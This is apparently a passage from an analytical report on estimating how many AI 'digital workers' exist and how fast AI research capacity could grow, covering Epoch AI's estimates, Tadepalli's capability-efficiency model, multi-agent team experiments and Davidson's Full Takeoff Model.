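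Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates in several ways how many human workers GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, could match. It starts with tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which Epoch AI estimates produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

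In *Compute as People*, the blogger Milkweed uses the prices of chips and AI services to estimate that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in about half an hour. The table applies all four conversions to OpenAI's chips and then to 8 million H100-equivalents, assuming that the rest of the world runs AI as efficiently as OpenAI did.

| Basis for one worker | H100s per worker | Workers on OpenAI's chips | Workers on 8 million H100s |
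|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of a brain | about 5 | 100,000 | about 2 million |
| Milkweed's price comparison | 0.5 | 1 million | 16 million |
| Tokens used on METR's tasks | 0.02 to 0.2 | 2.4 to 24 million | 40 to 400 million |
| Tokens at human thinking speed | 0.006 | 80 million | 1.3 billion |

Milkweed puts the number of human knowledge workers at roughly 1 billion. The AI workforce at the end of 2025 was therefore somewhere between 0.2% and somewhat more than 100% of the size of the human one. Most of this range comes from the compute per worker, which is uncertain by a factor of several hundred, while the number of chips is uncertain by less than a factor of two.

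A small part of this gap comes from working hours, since the brain calculation has each AI working around the clock and the token calculations assume an eight-hour day. Most of it comes from how little computation GPT-5 needs per token. Epoch AI estimates that running it at human thinking speed takes 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times less than the usual figure for a brain. Either the brain figure is far too high for this kind of work, or a token from GPT-5 is worth much less than a token of human thought. There is also probably no single correct number of AI workers, because the number depends on the task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than a person's thinking time would suggest, but more for the programming tasks.

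Epoch AI combines its two token methods to get a median estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI says these count as workers only on tasks that AI can already do. They aren't Davidson's human-level AIs, and OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees with them.

The estimates go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped TPUs (Google's AI chips) equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the quarter before. That is a tenth of the AI compute that all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Still, tripling every figure in the table would change the estimate much less than choosing a different row.

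### How fast the total grows

We can estimate a growth rate without knowing which row is right, because an error in the compute per worker cancels if it is the same factor every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses this approach to estimate the growth of "AI research effort", the research-relevant thinking of all active AI systems. The paper measures this effort informally by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. The quantity is close to Davidson's cognitive output, except that it is meant to separate AI's contribution from people's.

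MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the computing power used in the largest training runs, which grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these raise effective training compute more than tenfold a year. Developers can use the gain to build a model as capable as last year's that costs much less to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse put this saving at about tenfold a year, and they estimate that the physical compute for running models grows 2.5-fold a year. So the number of AI workers of a given ability that the world could run grows about 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

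This is the basis for their claim that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. They compare annual percentages. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate of 4%. But this ratio depends on the period over which growth is measured. Over a month, the same trends are about 31% and 0.33%, a ratio of 94. The AI total doubles about every two and a half months and the human total every 18 years, so by doubling time AI is about 80 times faster.

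The choice matters for another of their claims, that total research labour would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If annual growth falls from 2,400% to 24%, the claim holds once AI does about as much research as people. If each 25-fold increase takes 100 years rather than one, AI labour grows by 3.3% a year, slower than human research effort grows now.

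The 2.5-fold growth in runtime compute is the best supported of the numbers they multiply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was higher. These figures include training compute, so they apply to runtime compute only if runtime's share of the total stays about the same.

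The tenfold saving is less certain. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and by early 2025 a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, cost about $0.04. But prices include profit margins, and a small model can match an older one on an exam without matching it at everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue on theoretical grounds that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. The effect is weaker in one of their footnotes, where halving the running cost by shrinking the model takes about four times the effective training compute. In that case, a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes a model only about three times cheaper to run, and the number of AI workers grows about eightfold a year, which is still a doubling every four months.

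### Treating a better model as more workers

Developers use most of their progress to build better models rather than to run more copies of last year's model, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that people mostly use models close to the best available. The 25-fold figure therefore describes a workforce that developers and users could have but mostly don't choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this makes the figure an underestimate, because a given number of smarter AIs can often do far more together than twice as many older ones. They point out that in some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education.

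If customers could buy ten cheap answers for the price of one good answer and they choose the good one, it is worth at least as much to them as the ten. But a customer with one legal question has no use for ten answers, so her choice is weak evidence of how ten weaker AIs would compare with one better AI on a large research project. To count a better model as more workers, we need to know how many weaker copies it is worth. That number differs between tasks, and for some tasks there may be no number large enough.

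MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year for a decade. At that rate, a starting population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would pass the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about three years. Because growth is so fast, the several-hundred-fold uncertainty in the table would shift that date by only about two years at 25-fold annual growth and four years at fivefold growth.

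However, they define parity in two ways. In the main text, it means that AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive research work that people can do. In a footnote, it means that AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. AI could meet one definition years before the other. Suppose 1,000 researchers spend half their time on tasks that AI learns to do and half on tasks that it can't do, and every project needs both kinds of task in fixed proportions. With enough AI, the researchers can spend all their time on the second kind and finish twice as many projects. AI then contributes as much as another 1,000 researchers, which is parity by the footnote's definition, although it can do only half the work. Running 25 times as many copies the next year would add nothing, because the researchers would already be working full time on the tasks that AI can't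 do.

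## Whether many copies add up to greater ability

Anyone who uses a single figure for the total work of all AI systems assumes that enough weaker systems can replace a better one. Economists make the same assumption in their standard model of research, in which more total research effort means faster progress, whether it comes from a few brilliant people or many mediocre ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds it implausible that AI research effort adds up to a single total. If it did, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A thousand students could run more experiments than Radford, but if none of them can tell which experiments are worth running, it isn't obvious that a million would do any better than a thousand.

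### When weaker workers do add up

Many copies add up to greater ability when the work can be split into independent parts. If one copy of an AI can translate a product manual well enough, a thousand copies can translate a thousand manuals in the same time, without any of them needing to be a better translator.

Many copies can also solve some problems that a single copy would almost always fail to solve, provided that someone can check the answers. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof, and a computer can verify proofs. If the attempts are independent, 300 copies have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

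Without a way to check answers, the copies can only compare them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each copy is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 independent copies is then right about 98% of the time. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so the extra copies make things worse. In practice, copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, which weakens both effects. A choice of research direction is harder to check than a proof, because it may take a year of expensive work to find out whether the choice was good.

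Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, are more optimistic that many copies add up to greater ability. They imagine running millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, each orders of magnitude faster than before, and think it would be hard to deny that this was superintelligence, even if no single copy was better than a person. Research institutes already solve problems that no individual could. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to people working in parallel and specialising in different skills. AI groups today gain mostly from working in parallel, and it is an open question how much copies of one model can gain from specialising. Copies may also have an advantage over people because they can exchange information so quickly that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee without layers of managers.

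This argument assumes AIs can already do everything a person can. AIs would lack some skills for most of takeoff as Davidson defines it, and making more copies doesn't add a skill that none of them has.

### Counting tasks and workers separately

Tadepalli therefore describes AI with two quantities instead of one. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research work AI does on those tasks per unit of runtime compute. Multiplying efficiency by the available runtime compute gives total AI labour, in units of human researchers.

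Tadepalli treats the tasks as complements, so doing much more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. A laboratory with unlimited code but no time to decide what to test will make little progress. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far one task can make up for another. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If it is 1 or more, enough work on some tasks can make up for any shortage of the others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of automation.

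People can do every task, and he assumes that the laboratory assigns people and AIs so as to get the most research done. As long as AI labour is plentiful, people do only the tasks that AI can't. The amount of research the laboratory can do, or its research capacity, is then

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is AI labour and L is the number of human researchers.

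Suppose AI can do half the tasks and there are ten AI workers per human researcher, so α is 0.5, X is 10 and L is 1. The first term is 0.074 and the second is 0.321. Raising their sum, 0.395, to the power σ/(σ−1), which is about −1.56, gives 4.3, so the laboratory can do 4.3 times as much research as its people could alone. With 100 AI workers per human, the first term shrinks to 0.017 and capacity rises to 5.5. Capacity cannot exceed 5.9, its value if the first term were zero, however much AI labour is added.

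| AI workers per human researcher | Simple total of workers | Capacity if AI can do half the tasks | Capacity if AI can do nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.5 | 68 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.9 | 367 |

A simple total is nearly exact for an AI that can do 90% of the tasks and has ten workers per human. For an AI that can do 50% of the tasks and has 100 workers per human, it is about 18 times too high. It is also hard to make up for a narrower range of tasks by adding copies. With ten workers per human, an AI that could do 60% of the tasks would give a capacity of 5.9, about as much as unlimited copies of an AI that could do 50%.

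The top row shows the opposite problem. With one AI worker per human, an AI that can do nine tenths of the tasks is no more useful than one that can do half. There isn't enough AI labour to cover the extra tasks, so people keep doing some of them, and capacity equals the number of workers. (The formula above stops applying once the share of tasks that AI can do exceeds AI's share of the workforce.) If AI could do every task, capacity would always equal the number of workers. A headcount therefore measures capacity well at the end of takeoff, as with Genewein and colleagues' human-level copies, but can be badly wrong in the middle of it.

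The figure of 5.9 depends heavily on σ. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, capacity would only double, as it did for the 1,000 researchers who handed half their work to AI. The rest of the increase comes from abundant automated work making up for scarce human work, and nobody knows how much it can do so. Tadepalli notes that no estimate exists of the elasticity he needs, so he uses one from models of economic growth and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the maximum capacity with unlimited AI labour on half the tasks rises from 2 to 59 times human capacity.

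The model also keeps the assumption that Tadepalli objects to. Within each task, he still treats doing it better as equivalent to doing more of it. If choosing research directions is one of the tasks that AI can do, then enough mediocre choosers are worth one excellent chooser, which is the same problem as in the example of the first-year students. He acknowledges this, and finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. His model therefore leaves out acceleration from AI with better research judgement than any person.

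### Estimating how fast the task share grows

To apply the model, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is becoming able to do more research tasks. Nobody has a complete list of these tasks either. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only aggregate figures. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

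He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The share of research that AI can do is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks below that length. For tasks over four hours, he assumes the lengths follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon divides the share of work that AI can't do by the same factor, 2^k. He estimates k as 1.31, which means each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work.

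In the METR tasks that Tadepalli uses for this estimate, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours, so an AI with a four-hour horizon could do 26% of the work. By his formula, this would rise to 70% with an eight-hour horizon and 88% with a sixteen-hour horizon. The share measured directly from the tasks is 63% for eight hours. Tadepalli doesn't claim that these shares apply to real AI research, and he uses only the rate at which the remaining share shrinks.

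Even that rate is uncertain. Only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than four hours, and none is longer than 18.5. If he fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

A more basic problem is that length may not be what makes a task hard for AI. Radford might need only an hour to see that an experiment isn't worth running. By Tadepalli's rule, an AI with a two-hour horizon could do this as well as Radford, or at least make up for doing it worse by doing it more often, but his opening example suggests otherwise.

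### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Tadepalli built the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement takes more research than the last because the easiest ideas are found first. In his model, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to outpace this rising difficulty. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

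For each, he estimates a return, and acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns are above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. He estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability return is the number of times the ceiling on research capacity doubles. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He assumes training compute stays fixed during an intelligence explosion, so he combines only the software part with k and σ. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

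He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and in another 37% only the return on efficiency fell short. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and the data are weak. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, a firmer result that makes it the more likely bottleneck.

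According to Tadepalli, the best way to reduce the uncertainty is to measure how fast efficiency improves in the most advanced models and how that rate responds to research effort. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

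Estimates of this rate differ widely. One, based on the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Another, which includes only improvements that help models of any size equally, is a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period from 2012 to 2023. Divided by the same growth in staff, the first gives a return of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1. Tadepalli averages these with two others, giving half the weight to the first because it is the only one based on the cost of running models instead of training them.

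An explosion is impossible without capability, but within his ranges the capability return is usually high enough. Knowing the growth of time horizons more precisely would therefore remove almost none of the uncertainty. This conclusion assumes that longer horizons translate into a larger task share, which the simulations don't test. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it would count a million AI researchers as fully productive even while they waited for chips.

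### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have also tested directly whether several AI agents (models that take actions over many steps, such as searching the web or editing files) achieve more together than one does. The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models on six benchmarks, both alone and in teams of up to four. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. In others, they debated, or a coordinating agent assigned the work. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

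On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63%, a relative improvement of 81%. The work divides well because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about its regulators. On a planning benchmark in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting agent had anything necessary to do. The other four benchmarks showed mostly small gains or losses, and the average change over all six was −0.3%.

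These results show the effect of dividing a fixed amount of thinking among several agents. Estimates of total AI labour usually assume that more copies come with more computing power, and the gains can then be larger. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude models outperformed a single one by 90%, particularly on questions with several independent lines of inquiry. But such teams use many times as many tokens as a single model, so the extra thinking may explain much of the gain.

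Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, did add workers without fixing the budget. They gave teams of one to five copies of the same model 20 programming subtasks and timed them. In one version 18 of the subtasks were independent, in another half formed a chain in which each step needed the one before, and in a third 16 depended on each other. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, then s workers can speed it up by at most

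1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

With five workers, this limit is a 3.6-fold speed-up when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7-fold when half is, and 1.2-fold when 20% is. Teams gained most on the parallel version and almost nothing on the most sequential one. The typical speed-up on the parallel version was about 2.2-fold, significantly below the limit, although the shortfall was not significant for the Claude model when analysed separately.

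With unlimited workers, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − p), or twofold when half the work is parallel. This equals the ceiling in Tadepalli's model when σ is 0, but his ceiling comes from tasks that AI can't do and would disappear if AI could do them all. The limit that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested comes from steps that have to wait for other steps, and it would apply equally to copies of an AGI.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and coordination still adds overhead. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical effect behind this threshold disappears under a stricter correction. They tested the threshold on simulated customer service, with one agent talking to the customer, one using the database and one advising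 on company policy. The team scored 28 percentage points lower than a single agent on average, and it did worse in both cases where the threshold predicted it would do better. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

However, the agent that made this team's plans never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done much better, so the experiment is stronger evidence that organisation matters than that teams are bad at customer service.

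### Collective intelligence in groups of people

Psychologists disagree about a related question, whether some groups of people are generally more intelligent than others in a way that their members' intelligence doesn't explain. Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups various tasks and looked for a single underlying score that would account for their results on all of them. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that this score accounted for 43% of the variation in results, compared with the 30% to 50% that the equivalent score typically accounts for in individuals. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, the 2010 studies covered 192 groups of three to five people, and the correlation between a group's score and its members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups did better if their members were good at reading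 emotions and took equal turns in conversation.

Later analyses dispute this. *High-performing teams* cites studies by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. If they are right, a group's intelligence is mostly that of its members, and adding up individuals leaves out much less. The test of reading emotions is also in doubt, because most people score near the top of it. Neither side's results show whether greater numbers can replace ability, because all the groups were small and the score only ranks them against each other.

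### What to record besides the number of workers

A measure of collective capability has to separate the range of tasks AI can do from the amount of AI labour available to do them. Converting Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI into research capacity, for example, requires knowing what share of research tasks those workers could do. It would also help to know how much of their work people or programs can check, because that determines whether many unreliable attempts can replace one reliable one.

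Speed also has to be measured separately from the number of AIs. A million AIs working at human speed and 10,000 AIs working 100 times faster do the same total amount of work in a day. But if a project has 100 steps that each take a person a day and must be done in order, the million slower AIs need 100 days and the 10,000 faster ones need one day.

Finally, measuring collective capability requires testing AI systems in groups. On the Minecraft benchmark, the same models with the same budget succeeded 17% of the time when they worked separately and 35% when they used both a coordinator and direct discussion. A better way to organise AI workers could raise their collective capability considerably without a new model or more chips.

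## How a growth model supplies the missing numbers

Davidson forecasts that the full-automation share will take about three years to rise from 20% to 100%. This forecast comes from a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, rather than from measurements. The model assigns a task share to every amount of compute a developer might use to train an AI.

The simulation counts effective training compute, which is the number of operations in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as many operations as 2020 algorithms for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten 2020 operations. The model assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Under this assumption, better algorithms only reduce the number of operations needed to train it.

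### From compute to a share of tasks

Davidson first guesses the effective compute required to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks. His central figure is 10^36 operations, which he adapts from biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra's framework for estimating the compute for human-level AI partly by comparison with brains. He then guesses the ratio between that figure and the compute required to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). His best guess is 10,000, which puts the requirement for the 20% level at 10^32 operations.

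The model's code draws a curve through these two points. It adds a point for 50% of tasks at about 5 × 10^33 operations, extends the curve from 20% down to zero at 10^30, and joins the points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^33 operations. On the logarithmic scale, this run is at 33, the 20% point is at 32, and the 50% point is at about 33.7. The run is about 59% of the way from the 20% point to the 50% point, so the task share is 20% plus 59% of the 30-point gap, or about 38%.

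| Effective compute in the largest run | Task share in the model |
|---|---|
| 10^30 | 0% |
| 10^31 | 9% |
| 10^32 | 20% |
| 10^33 | 38% |
| 10^34 | 56% |
| 10^35 | 78% |
| 10^36 | 100% |

This calculation uses no test results from any AI, and its result is very sensitive to the gap. If the gap were 100 instead of 10,000, the curve would reach zero at 10^33, and the AI in the example would have a task share of 0% instead of 38%.

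The shape of the curve also links the easiest tasks to the hardest ones in a way that is hard to justify. Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than expected, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same. In the code, the requirement for 5% of tasks then falls about twelvefold. Investors in the model notice AI's potential about two and a half years sooner, although the evidence was only about the hardest tasks.

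### How automation feeds back into compute

At each step of the simulation, the model multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the operations a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The result is the effective compute, which the curve converts into a task share. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three equations then give the output of the economy, of hardware research and of software research, and these outputs determine the money, chips and algorithms available at the next step.

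Suppose the largest run reaches 10^32 operations, so that AI can perform 20% of tasks. People who did those tasks move to the other 80%, which therefore get 1.25 times as much human work. If AI's output on its own tasks grows by the same factor, total output rises 1.25-fold. With unlimited AI labour, it would rise about twofold. Tadepalli's model has the same kind of ceiling. When AI can perform half the tasks, output can rise at most eightfold in Davidson's model and 5.9-fold in Tadepalli's.

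AI gives research a similar boost, which multiplies with any increase in spending. If companies double their research budgets and AI doubles what each dollar achieves, research effort quadruples. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research multiplies the operations per dollar by about 30. A richer economy also spends more on training. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. All of this raises effective compute, which raises the task share, and the cycle repeats.

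The model also assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Investment in hardware research then grows by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the fraction of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it hits a limit. The growth in this fraction can multiply effective compute by ten or more within a few years, even without better chips or algorithms.

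### Three years, give or take

Davidson's June 2023 summary shows how much each part of the model contributes. In a simple calculation without any help from AI, effective compute grows about threefold a year and crosses a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthens this to 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research and output shortens it to five.

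He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, while a tenth of takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years and a tenth lasted more than 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because he redrew any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This ruled out many draws in which AGI was easy to reach and the gap was large, and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The results therefore depend on his belief that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks in 2023, which he had inferred from the size of the AI market.

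Published versions of the results differ slightly. The June 2023 simulations have a median date of 2043 for AI that can automate everything. The undated *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written about an earlier draft, Davidson put a 50% chance on a takeoff of less than three years and 25% on less than one. His personal median was still three years in June 2023, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He had adjusted the simulation results for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. The similar medians all come from the same model and much the same guesses, so they don't independently confirm each other.

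The compute required for AGI affects takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the date moved from 2043 to about 2034. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so a lower requirement means a smaller gap. It also means developers would still be using a small fraction of the world's chips when takeoff began, and could cross much of the gap just by using more of them. The next most important inputs are how much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles, and how much algorithms improve for a given amount of research.

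### When a task counts as automated

In the model, a task counts towards the full-automation share once there is enough AI that moving all its workers to other tasks is profitable. The amount of AI needed depends on what else those workers could do.

Suppose 100 people divide their time equally between two equally important tasks, and AI learns to do the first. If AI does as much of it as 50 people did, some people should still work on it, because moving all 100 to the second task would leave too little of the first done. Everyone leaves the first task only when AI does at least 100 people's worth of it, twice what people did before. In general, if tasks are equally important and AI can perform a share x of them, people leave those tasks entirely only when AI produces at least 1 ÷ (1 − x) times the old human output on each. That is 1.25 times when AI can perform 20% of tasks and ten times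 when it can perform 90%.

The amount of AI that counts as "enough" rises during takeoff because the model assumes that workers move between tasks instantly and at no cost. Comparing AI's output with what people produced in 2020 would give a higher full-automation share on the same day.

In Davidson's central scenario this makes little difference, because developers could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time they trained the first one. But with that much compute, developers could also make an AI more capable by letting it think for longer. In one OpenAI test, generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks longer thinking could cut the training compute required for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A trained AI therefore has no single task share, because the share depends on how much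 runtime compute people are willing to use for each task.

### Evidence about the size of the gap

Davidson says that evidence from biology and machine learning only weakly informs the gap, and he considers anything from ten to 100 million plausible.

Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2. After trying both models, he guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more improvements of that size, which implies a gap of about 90,000-fold in training compute. A comparison based on brain size gives a smaller number. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. He extrapolated this "heroically" to a brain ten times larger, which would add about 120 points, enough in his view to cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about 100-fold.

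Differences in task length could make the gap much larger. If training on problems that take ten seconds is enough for 20% of tasks, but the rest require training on problems that take a month, the gap is a factor of more than 100,000. Practical barriers to automating only part of a job suggest a smaller gap. Davidson's 10,000 is a compromise between these considerations.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited reviewer calls some of this evidence a category error. The gap is between the paid tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest for it, so the compute needed to go from a weak Go player to a champion is weak evidence of its size. AI has passed the best humans in some fields before reaching the weakest in others. The reviewer accepts the comparison of brains only as a lower bound, because a ranking by IQ leaves out the differences between what is hard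 for people and what is hard for AI. Lower bounds also shouldn't be averaged. If three methods show that the gap is at least 10, at least 100 and at least 10,000, then it is at least 10,000.

This criticism seems right, and *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* concedes part of it, noting that the brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single dimension. Correcting the problem would widen the gap and slow takeoff. But the reviewer expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because some new technique might bring AI to full capability within a few years, and the model can't represent such a jump.

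The reviewer also objects to effective compute itself. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In one comparison, the advantage of transformers grew with the size of the training run, and extrapolating from 10^24 operations to 10^36 makes the advantage about 150 times larger. If that is typical, the number of old operations that a new one is worth depends on the size of the training run, so effective compute can't be calculated by multiplying operations by a single efficiency.

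### The share in 2026 according to the model

By 2023, developers had completed a training run of about 3 × 10^24 operations. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates for training compute and algorithms combine to about 13.5-fold a year, which would bring the largest run to roughly 3 × 10^28 by late 2026. The published curve rises above zero only at 10^30. Under the model's default settings, AI therefore performs 0% of cognitive tasks in 2026 and 1% in about 2029.

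Other settings give very different answers. Davidson writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he expects the gap between 1% and 20% of tasks to be at least about as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, but the code doesn't draw the curve that way. If both gaps were a factor of 10,000, AI could perform 1% of tasks at 10^28 operations and about 3% in late 2026. If AGI required only 3 × 10^29 operations, the gap were a factor of 100 and the returns to software research were twice as high, AI in the model would automate 32% of AI research tasks in 2026.

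No existing measurement shows directly which of these is closest, because nobody has run the year-long trials that the definition of the task share requires. But other parts of the model make predictions that can be checked. After the world wakes up, Davidson expects both spending on chips and operations per dollar to double about every three years at first, so the amount of compute bought per year would grow about 1.6-fold annually. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Investors have evidently woken up, and in the default scenario they do so only when AI can automate 6% of tasks. That scenario is therefore wrong as a whole. Investors may have acted on what they expected AI to do later, so their spending doesn't show that AI could automate 6% of tasks in 2025.

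The speed of AI research would be a better test. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3-fold, and automating 40% about 1.8-fold. A reliable finding that AI had nearly doubled the pace of AI research would be strong evidence that the automated share of tasks isn't near zero. It wouldn't give the exact share, because AI can also speed people up on tasks it can't automate.

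The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following decade, and weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020. The reviewer also asked for surprising predictions that could be tested by about 2027. These checks could discredit the forecasts of compute and investment, but they would not reveal the task share, because there is no record of past shares to compare with the model's.

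### Starting from trends in coding

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, also has a model driven by effective compute, but the model fits part of the curve to trends in existing AI. Its first milestone, the "Automated Coder", is defined by programming alone rather than by a share of all tasks. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

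At first the group used only METR's time horizons to predict when this will happen. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, shows how much judgement that involves. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mainly because of new data from METR. He also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

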